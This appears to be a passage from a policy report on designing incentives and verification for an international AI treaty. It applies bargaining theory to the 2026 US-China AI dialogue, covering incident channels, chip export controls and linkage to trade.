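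**Restoring restrictions** after a breach works best when it is the default. Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this process to restore the sanctions in September 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. Iran had no comparable penalty to impose when the United States left the deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. An AI treaty would therefore need a penalty for a payer that leaves without cause, such as losing the money it had placed in custody.

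**Verification** has to be good enough to trigger the other tools. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that states might cooperate only if they can check each other's compliance because, for some risks, a country that complied alone could disadvantage itself while doing little to reduce the danger.

The compliance example gives a rough idea of how good verification would have to be, still with δ at 0.9:

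- **Missed violations.** The threatened loss of 54 outweighs a gain of 40 only if the chance of detection is above about 74 per cent.
- **Slow detection.** If the cheater collects three more payments before anyone notices, it loses only about 39, so cheating pays.
- **False alarms.** If an honest country has a 5 per cent chance in each period of wrongly losing its payments for good, the payments are worth about 35 to it. It then has little reason to stay honest.

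The last problem is a reason to use suspensions that grow with the seriousness of the breach and end when the country clears its name. A single permanent penalty would deter more strongly, but governments might be afraid to use it when the evidence is doubtful.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes comparing agreements by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning the race. It argues that defecting first may bring less advantage under an agreement that relies on verification, even though such an agreement looks unstable because it leaves countries able to restart quickly. The advantage is presumably smaller because the other side can restart quickly too. If detection were almost immediate, a defector would have to finish its decisive step very fast, perhaps within hours.

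None of these tools works if breaking out would leave the other side unable to respond. Fearon's gunslingers can't rely on future retaliation, because whoever is shot first would be dead. In a model by the political scientist Dustin Tingley, a longer future can even make war more likely when one side expects to grow stronger, since its rival has more to lose by waiting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. If a breakout could be that decisive, a treaty would have to make it physically difficult, because future payments would not be enough to prevent it.

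### What to offer before, at and after signature

Zartman describes a dangerous period in peace agreements, after rebels have given up their weapons but before they have a secure place in the state. Negotiators can shorten it by giving the rebels positions of authority immediately. An AI treaty could have a similar gap if the limits began at signature and the benefits arrived a year later. But a party that delivered all the benefits at signature would have nothing left to withhold. The order below is meant to avoid both problems.

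| When | What to offer | Purpose | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before talks | A trial inspection, warnings about serious accidents, and a small benefit with an expiry date | To show that the giver can deliver | Anything large that the recipient could keep |
| At signature | Enough money or access to cover the first costs of the limits, with later payments placed in custody | To close the gap between limits and benefits | Anything that would help to train a forbidden model |
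| After verified compliance | Larger and longer commitments, such as market access or a share of profits | To make staying more valuable each year | Chips that would take a country past the danger line |

Small early offers also suit what inducements seem able to achieve. Elliott, reviewing research on economic carrots and sticks, reports Haass and O'Sullivan's conclusion that engagement mostly achieves modest goals and occasionally ambitious ones. A government might accept a trial inspection of one data centre in return for a benefit too small to persuade it to cap its whole industry.

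*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also proposes stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building and ending with a full set of limits. It argues that arms control has usually developed this way, and that governments could begin before they have the political will for a full agreement. But they might stop after the easy early stages. To discourage this, the benefits of each stage could expire unless the next stage began on time.

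### The trouble with early benefits

Benefits given freely before a treaty is signed become part of the status quo, so the parties have less to gain by signing. But once people have enjoyed a benefit, the threat of losing it can be powerful. Zartman found this was true even of development that had only been promised.

The signing rule shows how far apart these effects can be. In the tolerable pause, with losses weighted at 2.25, a government had to be about 96 per cent sure of receiving the promised 30. Suppose the giver now supplies 10 of the 30 in advance:

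- If the government keeps the 10 whether or not it signs, the treaty offers only another 20, and even complete certainty about receiving it isn't enough.
- If the 10 is a trial that ends without a signature, and the government has come to think of it as its own, it needs to be only about 31 per cent sure of receiving the rest.

The second result depends on the government believing that the trial will end. Extending it even once "to give talks more time" would turn it into a gift. Withdrawal might also look like punishment and drive away a government that came to the talks because it liked the offer. The giver should therefore announce the end date when the trial begins and choose something people would miss but could safely do without, such as research computing time rather than hospital systems.

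### People who lose from a deal

A treaty can benefit a country and still threaten the people who run it. Powell models a faction that takes its country to war because fighting improves the faction's chance of staying in power, even though a settlement would leave the country better off.

His logic also applies to a treaty. Suppose a treaty is worth 100 to a country and continued rivalry is worth 80. The faction in office always gets 70 per cent of the total, and the other faction gets 30. The current leaders expect a 90 per cent chance of staying in office if the rivalry continues, but only 50 per cent if they sign. They expect 50 from the treaty and 52.8 from the rivalry, so they refuse. Their opponents could promise to share the extra wealth later, but would have no reason to keep that promise once in power.

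Making the whole offer larger may not solve this, and can make it worse. *The Hurting Way Out* (Görzig and Hofmann 2016) argues that generous peace offers strengthen the resistance of factions that the deal excludes. Its example is Israeli prime minister Ehud Olmert's 2008 offer to the Palestinians. A good agreement would have strengthened Fatah, which was negotiating, and weakened its excluded rival, Hamas. The offer's generosity also suggested to Hamas that Israel was yielding and might give more. The paper draws on only a few attempts to settle one conflict, and AI companies are not armed movements. But an offer that enriched one ministry or developer could turn its competitors against the treaty in much the same way.

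A designer should therefore ask what each group that could block the deal would lose, and whether something specific could replace it. Chip companies might accept guaranteed orders for machines that run existing models. Developers might accept payment for idle data centres. A security service is harder to compensate, because it fears losing an advantage over the rival. A role in the inspections might win it over by giving it a view inside the rival's data centres.

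Benefits can also create supporters of the treaty. If universities and businesses in the recipient country come to rely on the access it provides, they have a reason to oppose a breakout. In the country providing the benefits, suppliers that earn money from the deliveries have a reason to resist cancellation. These groups take time to form, so the treaty is probably most vulnerable in its first years and at the first change of government.

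### Signs that an offer is failing

Very easy agreement on the terms can be a warning, before anyone signs, that the deal won't last. In Fearon's model, states that don't expect to enforce a deal have no reason to bargain seriously, and may concede good terms that they never intend to honour. Hard bargaining over details suggests that the parties expect the details to matter. A request for more money at signature and less later is also worrying, because a government would want this if it didn't expect the treaty to last.

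After signature, an observer could look for these signs:

- **The payer misses deliveries and offers no remedy.** The recipient will start to discount everything that is still due.
- **Payments continue after a failed inspection.** The benefits have become unconditional in practice, whatever the text says.
- **The recipient is replacing the benefit.** It may be building its own supply because it fears dependence, or because it plans to leave. In either case, the threat to cut it off is losing force.
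- **Leaders stop defending the gain at home.** If only diplomats still mention it, opponents may soon be able to end the treaty cheaply.
- **A forbidden model takes fewer chips to train than inspectors can reliably find.** The treaty has then reached Koopmanschap and Barten's breaking point, even if every member is still complying.

Late deliveries are the easiest of these to fix, since the payer can make them up and place the next few payments in custody. If the recipient no longer needs the benefit, providing more of it won't help, and the parties have to find something else it wants. A fall in the number of chips required is the hardest to deal with, because it calls for lower limits and wider inspections, and governments that agreed to the old terms may not agree to those. The treaty should therefore include dates for reviewing the threshold when it is first signed, and keep some benefits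 in reserve to offer in exchange for tightening it.

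## Whether the United States and China face such an opportunity

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three summits in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Their governments have started a dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel for serious incidents. No draft treaty is public, so an observer has to apply the five signs to what the two sides say and do. None of the officials and analysts quoted here uses Zartman's idea of an enticing opportunity, so the comparison is this report's interpretation.

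### How the talks began

The two governments had met once before to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Still, the newsletter aisafetychina credits that dialogue with an agreement later that year to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The governments then held no formal talks on AI risk for two years.

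In April 2026 Anthropic declined to publicly release its Mythos Preview model, which it said had found security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026), this was the immediate catalyst for discussing AI safety in Beijing. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had talked about guardrails, but didn't say which ones. A few days later China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

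Before the September summit, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI dangers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026), Trump then posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, while Xi, at the White House, called for AI to stay under human control. After the summit, the White House announced in a fact sheet a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

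The fact sheet doesn't define an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Experts who spoke to VOA suggested possible triggers, such as an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

### What each side says about Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides would next exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports.

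On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. According to the Chinese newspaper Global Times (2026), the new rules restrict remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed them. The rules cover data centres outside China where Chinese organisations can rent computing power.

Trump and Xi met three days later. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. Trump was vaguer in a 20 November briefing covered by KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails" but gave no details or dates. In the Chinese foreign ministry's account, both leaders called for cooperation, but no specific safety mechanism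 is described, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These accounts show at most that the two leaders intend to work on guardrails.

The accounts also differ on military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major operations by itself. The Chinese account in Global Times reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention military decisions. Washington had not published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared.

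The evidence for the military pledge is therefore Bessent's description. The pledge is plausible, because the two governments had already agreed on something similar for nuclear weapons. But it would limit how armed forces use AI, not how capable developers can make it, and the two sides would give up little if neither had wanted to hand such decisions to a machine.

Neither government has accepted a slowdown. *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said in September that China had "already rejected" one. Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI wins.

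### The gains on the table

| Gain | Where it stood after Shenzhen | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about serious AI incidents | Agreed in principle, with no public definition of an incident | An agreement on what to report |
| Methods for testing advanced models | Bessent expected an exchange | Partly on agreement, since each country can test its own models |
| Tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction | A framework, with the cuts still to be finalised | A trade agreement |
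| Chinese purchases of American farm goods | Pledged, and Trump wanted more | A trade agreement |
| Advanced chips | Licensed sales of some older chips; tighter limits on remote access | An American decision |

In the published accounts, neither government has made any of these gains conditional on limits to AI. Under the signing rule, gains affect a government's decision only if they depend on its signing. Suppose a government in the earlier example of a tolerable pause values tariff cuts at 12. If it gets them whatever it does about AI, they don't affect its decision, and the same is true of WAICO benefits that a country can keep either way. If it can get the tariff cuts only by accepting limits, and is certain of getting them, it would sign even if it expected none of the treaty's other promised benefits.

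The governments seem to prefer keeping trade separate from AI. *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that their new Board of Trade deals with "non-sensitive goods". In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the consultant George Chen said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls and that early results could build trust. Tying tariffs to AI would put those easier gains at risk.

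Chips are the more obvious thing to link to AI limits. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Washington should consider loosening export controls in exchange for an AI safety pact. Of the ideas raised around these talks, this comes closest to an enticing opportunity because it would give China something it wants and can't yet make for itself, although chips are also the riskiest thing to offer a rival.

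The idea would also meet resistance in Washington. Before the September summit, the Heritage Foundation's *Xi Comes to Washington* (2026) warned against trading lasting strategic advantages for temporary diplomatic gains. Democrats, who won control of Congress in November, are signalling that they will push for strict chip controls, according to an analyst quoted by The Straits Times.

The offer may also be losing value. The most advanced chip China can buy under licence is the H200, made by the American company Nvidia. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own supply. But he thinks they are probably many years behind, so better chips might still tempt them.

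The November rule could make a bargain either harder or easier. Before the rule, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argued that framing Chinese progress as illicit would make technical safety talks harder. But the United States could now offer to partly restore access to rented computing power in return for limits that inspectors can check. Beijing might see this as the end of a penalty rather than as a gift, much as Shamir may have seen the loan guarantees before Madrid.

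### The five signs in the 2026 talks

The first sign of such an opportunity is that leaders name a specific gain as a reason to talk. On AI, they mostly name dangers. Bessent wants to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. Trump explained the joint guardrails by saying the technology "may be too super". Xi speaks of safety risks and human control. The September fact sheet does mention benefits, and the Chinese foreign ministry said in May that the two countries should promote AI's development as well as its governance. In September China also called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). But these statements are too general to identify anything a treaty would supply. Trump is much more specific about trade, where he openly wants China to buy more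 from American farmers.

Warnings about incidents are the best example of a gain that depends on agreement, since only the other government can supply them. The trade gains also require an agreement, but not one about AI. So this sign is present, though the gain from warnings is small compared with what either side would give up by limiting its developers.

It is harder to judge whether the decision-makers want a deal. In Washington, Bessent has favoured modest, voluntary guardrails, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has supported selling chips to China. But Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and Sacks thinks nobody could verify Chinese promises. Officials who mainly want to preserve the American lead have little to gain from the talks. OpenAI and Anthropic also want to preserve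 that lead, although both have called for cooperation with China on safety.

Outsiders know less about Beijing. Xi put AI first when he listed the subjects for discussion at the White House, and a US official told the Los Angeles Times that people in China were increasingly worried about whether either government could contain the technology. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, has publicly supported building up the dialogue. We can't infer from this what China's security services or AI companies would accept.

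The sign with the least evidence is that either side prefers an agreement to waiting. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the day after the meeting Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. China has not publicly offered to limit its own developers. The best evidence of such a preference is Trump's change of tone. He had long argued that regulation would help China, and in September he wanted no new limits, but two months later he announced joint guardrails. He has given up nothing yet, though, and he can change his mind again before anyone writes the guardrails down.

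The two sides also doubt each other's motives. Chris McGuire, who led American AI policy towards China at the National Security Council under President Biden, wrote in May that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety" and mainly wants access to chips. Before the September summit, Chinese commentators said Washington had asked for the AI talks because it feared it was losing ground, according to Asia Times (2026). Private contacts may be more encouraging than these public statements, as they were in the conflicts Pruitt studied.

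On this evidence, the two governments do not yet face an enticing opportunity, mainly because nobody has made them an offer. They don't appear to be in a hurting stalemate either. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that Bessent said in May that the United States could hold the talks "because we are in the lead". McGuire thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If both are right, each side still thinks it can win.

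### Fear, trade or cheap gestures?

If neither a hurting stalemate nor an enticing opportunity explains the talks, why are they happening? There are three plausible readings.

**Fear of accidents.** Leaders began discussing AI safety a few weeks after the Mythos announcement. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that worries about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the summit agenda by September. Trump announced the November guardrails while under pressure over growing technology outages in the United States. The subjects also fit this fear, since people who fear accidents would want warnings, tests and human control. A publication from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, argues that AI-enabled cyber incidents could look like deliberate escalation, and that neither country benefits if more people can misuse biology.

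The leaders see a possible catastrophe ahead, which Zartman would count as a push toward agreement, but they don't think they are in the deadlock he expects to accompany it. That may be why their fear has led them to ask for warnings about accidents rather than limits on the race.

**The wider relationship.** Trump and Xi also want calm relations and trade. Bessent handles both AI and trade, and the two subjects have come up together at every summit. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted by The Straits Times, thinks Xi needs Trump's goodwill to stop a spiral of American export controls. Talking about AI safety would be an easy way to keep that goodwill. The outside powers in Cambodia similarly settled a side issue for the sake of better relations.

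But progress on one subject does not always come with progress on another. Rare earths and chips were part of the same negotiations in May, yet they did not advance together in Beijing, according to The Next Web (2026). And if Beijing were discussing AI mainly to get chips, the November rule should have made it less willing to talk. China's account of the meeting three days later still included a promise of more cooperation on AI, though Beijing may have been hoping to prevent the next rule.

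A dialogue, an undefined incident channel and unwritten guardrails commit neither government to much. Both leaders can use them to look responsible while their countries' developers carry on as before. The ambiguity may even help the leaders. Liu (2026) found in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that the two governments announced the same phrase after the May summit but meant different things by it.

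Talks that demand little of either side can still lead to agreements, though. The 2024 dialogue itself went badly, but the two countries later reached the agreement on nuclear weapons. Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, said before the September summit that the leaders didn't need a formal agreement and only had to "create political space" by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. McGuire doubts Beijing's good faith but thinks the dialogue could help build confidence.

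The readings are compatible, and a mixture seems most likely. Fear best explains why AI reached the agenda in 2026 and why the talks concentrate on accidents. The wider relationship helps explain why the leaders kept meeting despite the chip dispute. The terms they have announced so far fit the idea that they are making gestures that commit them to little. But the readings imply different predictions about what happens next.

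| Event | If fear is the driver | If the wider relationship is the driver | If the talks are cheap gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months pass without a serious AI incident | Interest fades | Talks continue while relations are good | Talks continue, with little content |
| The trade truce collapses | Talks on accidents continue | AI talks stall too | Either side drops them when they stop being useful |
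| A serious accident happens in one country | It sends a prompt and detailed warning | The warning depends on relations at the time | The warning is late, vague or missing |
| Officials ask for a shared definition of an incident and laws that make companies report | Both governments adopt them | They adopt them as part of a larger bargain | They keep postponing them |

One event won't be conclusive, since a government could fear accidents and still hide an embarrassing one. Reporting laws would be particularly informative because they would impose burdens at home. An official text on military AI that both governments published in the same words would be particularly informative too.

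None of these events would show that shared gains were drawing the two sides in. That would require a government to make a concession to get a specific benefit it couldn't get otherwise. The case for an enticing opportunity would be much stronger if China agreed to let inspectors into a data centre in return for access to rented chips, and both governments defended the exchange to their own officials. If China accepted the same inspection only after an accident had frightened it, that would instead strengthen the case that the two sides were being pushed into agreement.

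Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and the trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. In Miami they could define the joint guardrails in writing. They will probably also have to decide on the truce and the tariff cuts, so they could tie AI to trade gains that both already want, if either is willing to risk the trade deal.
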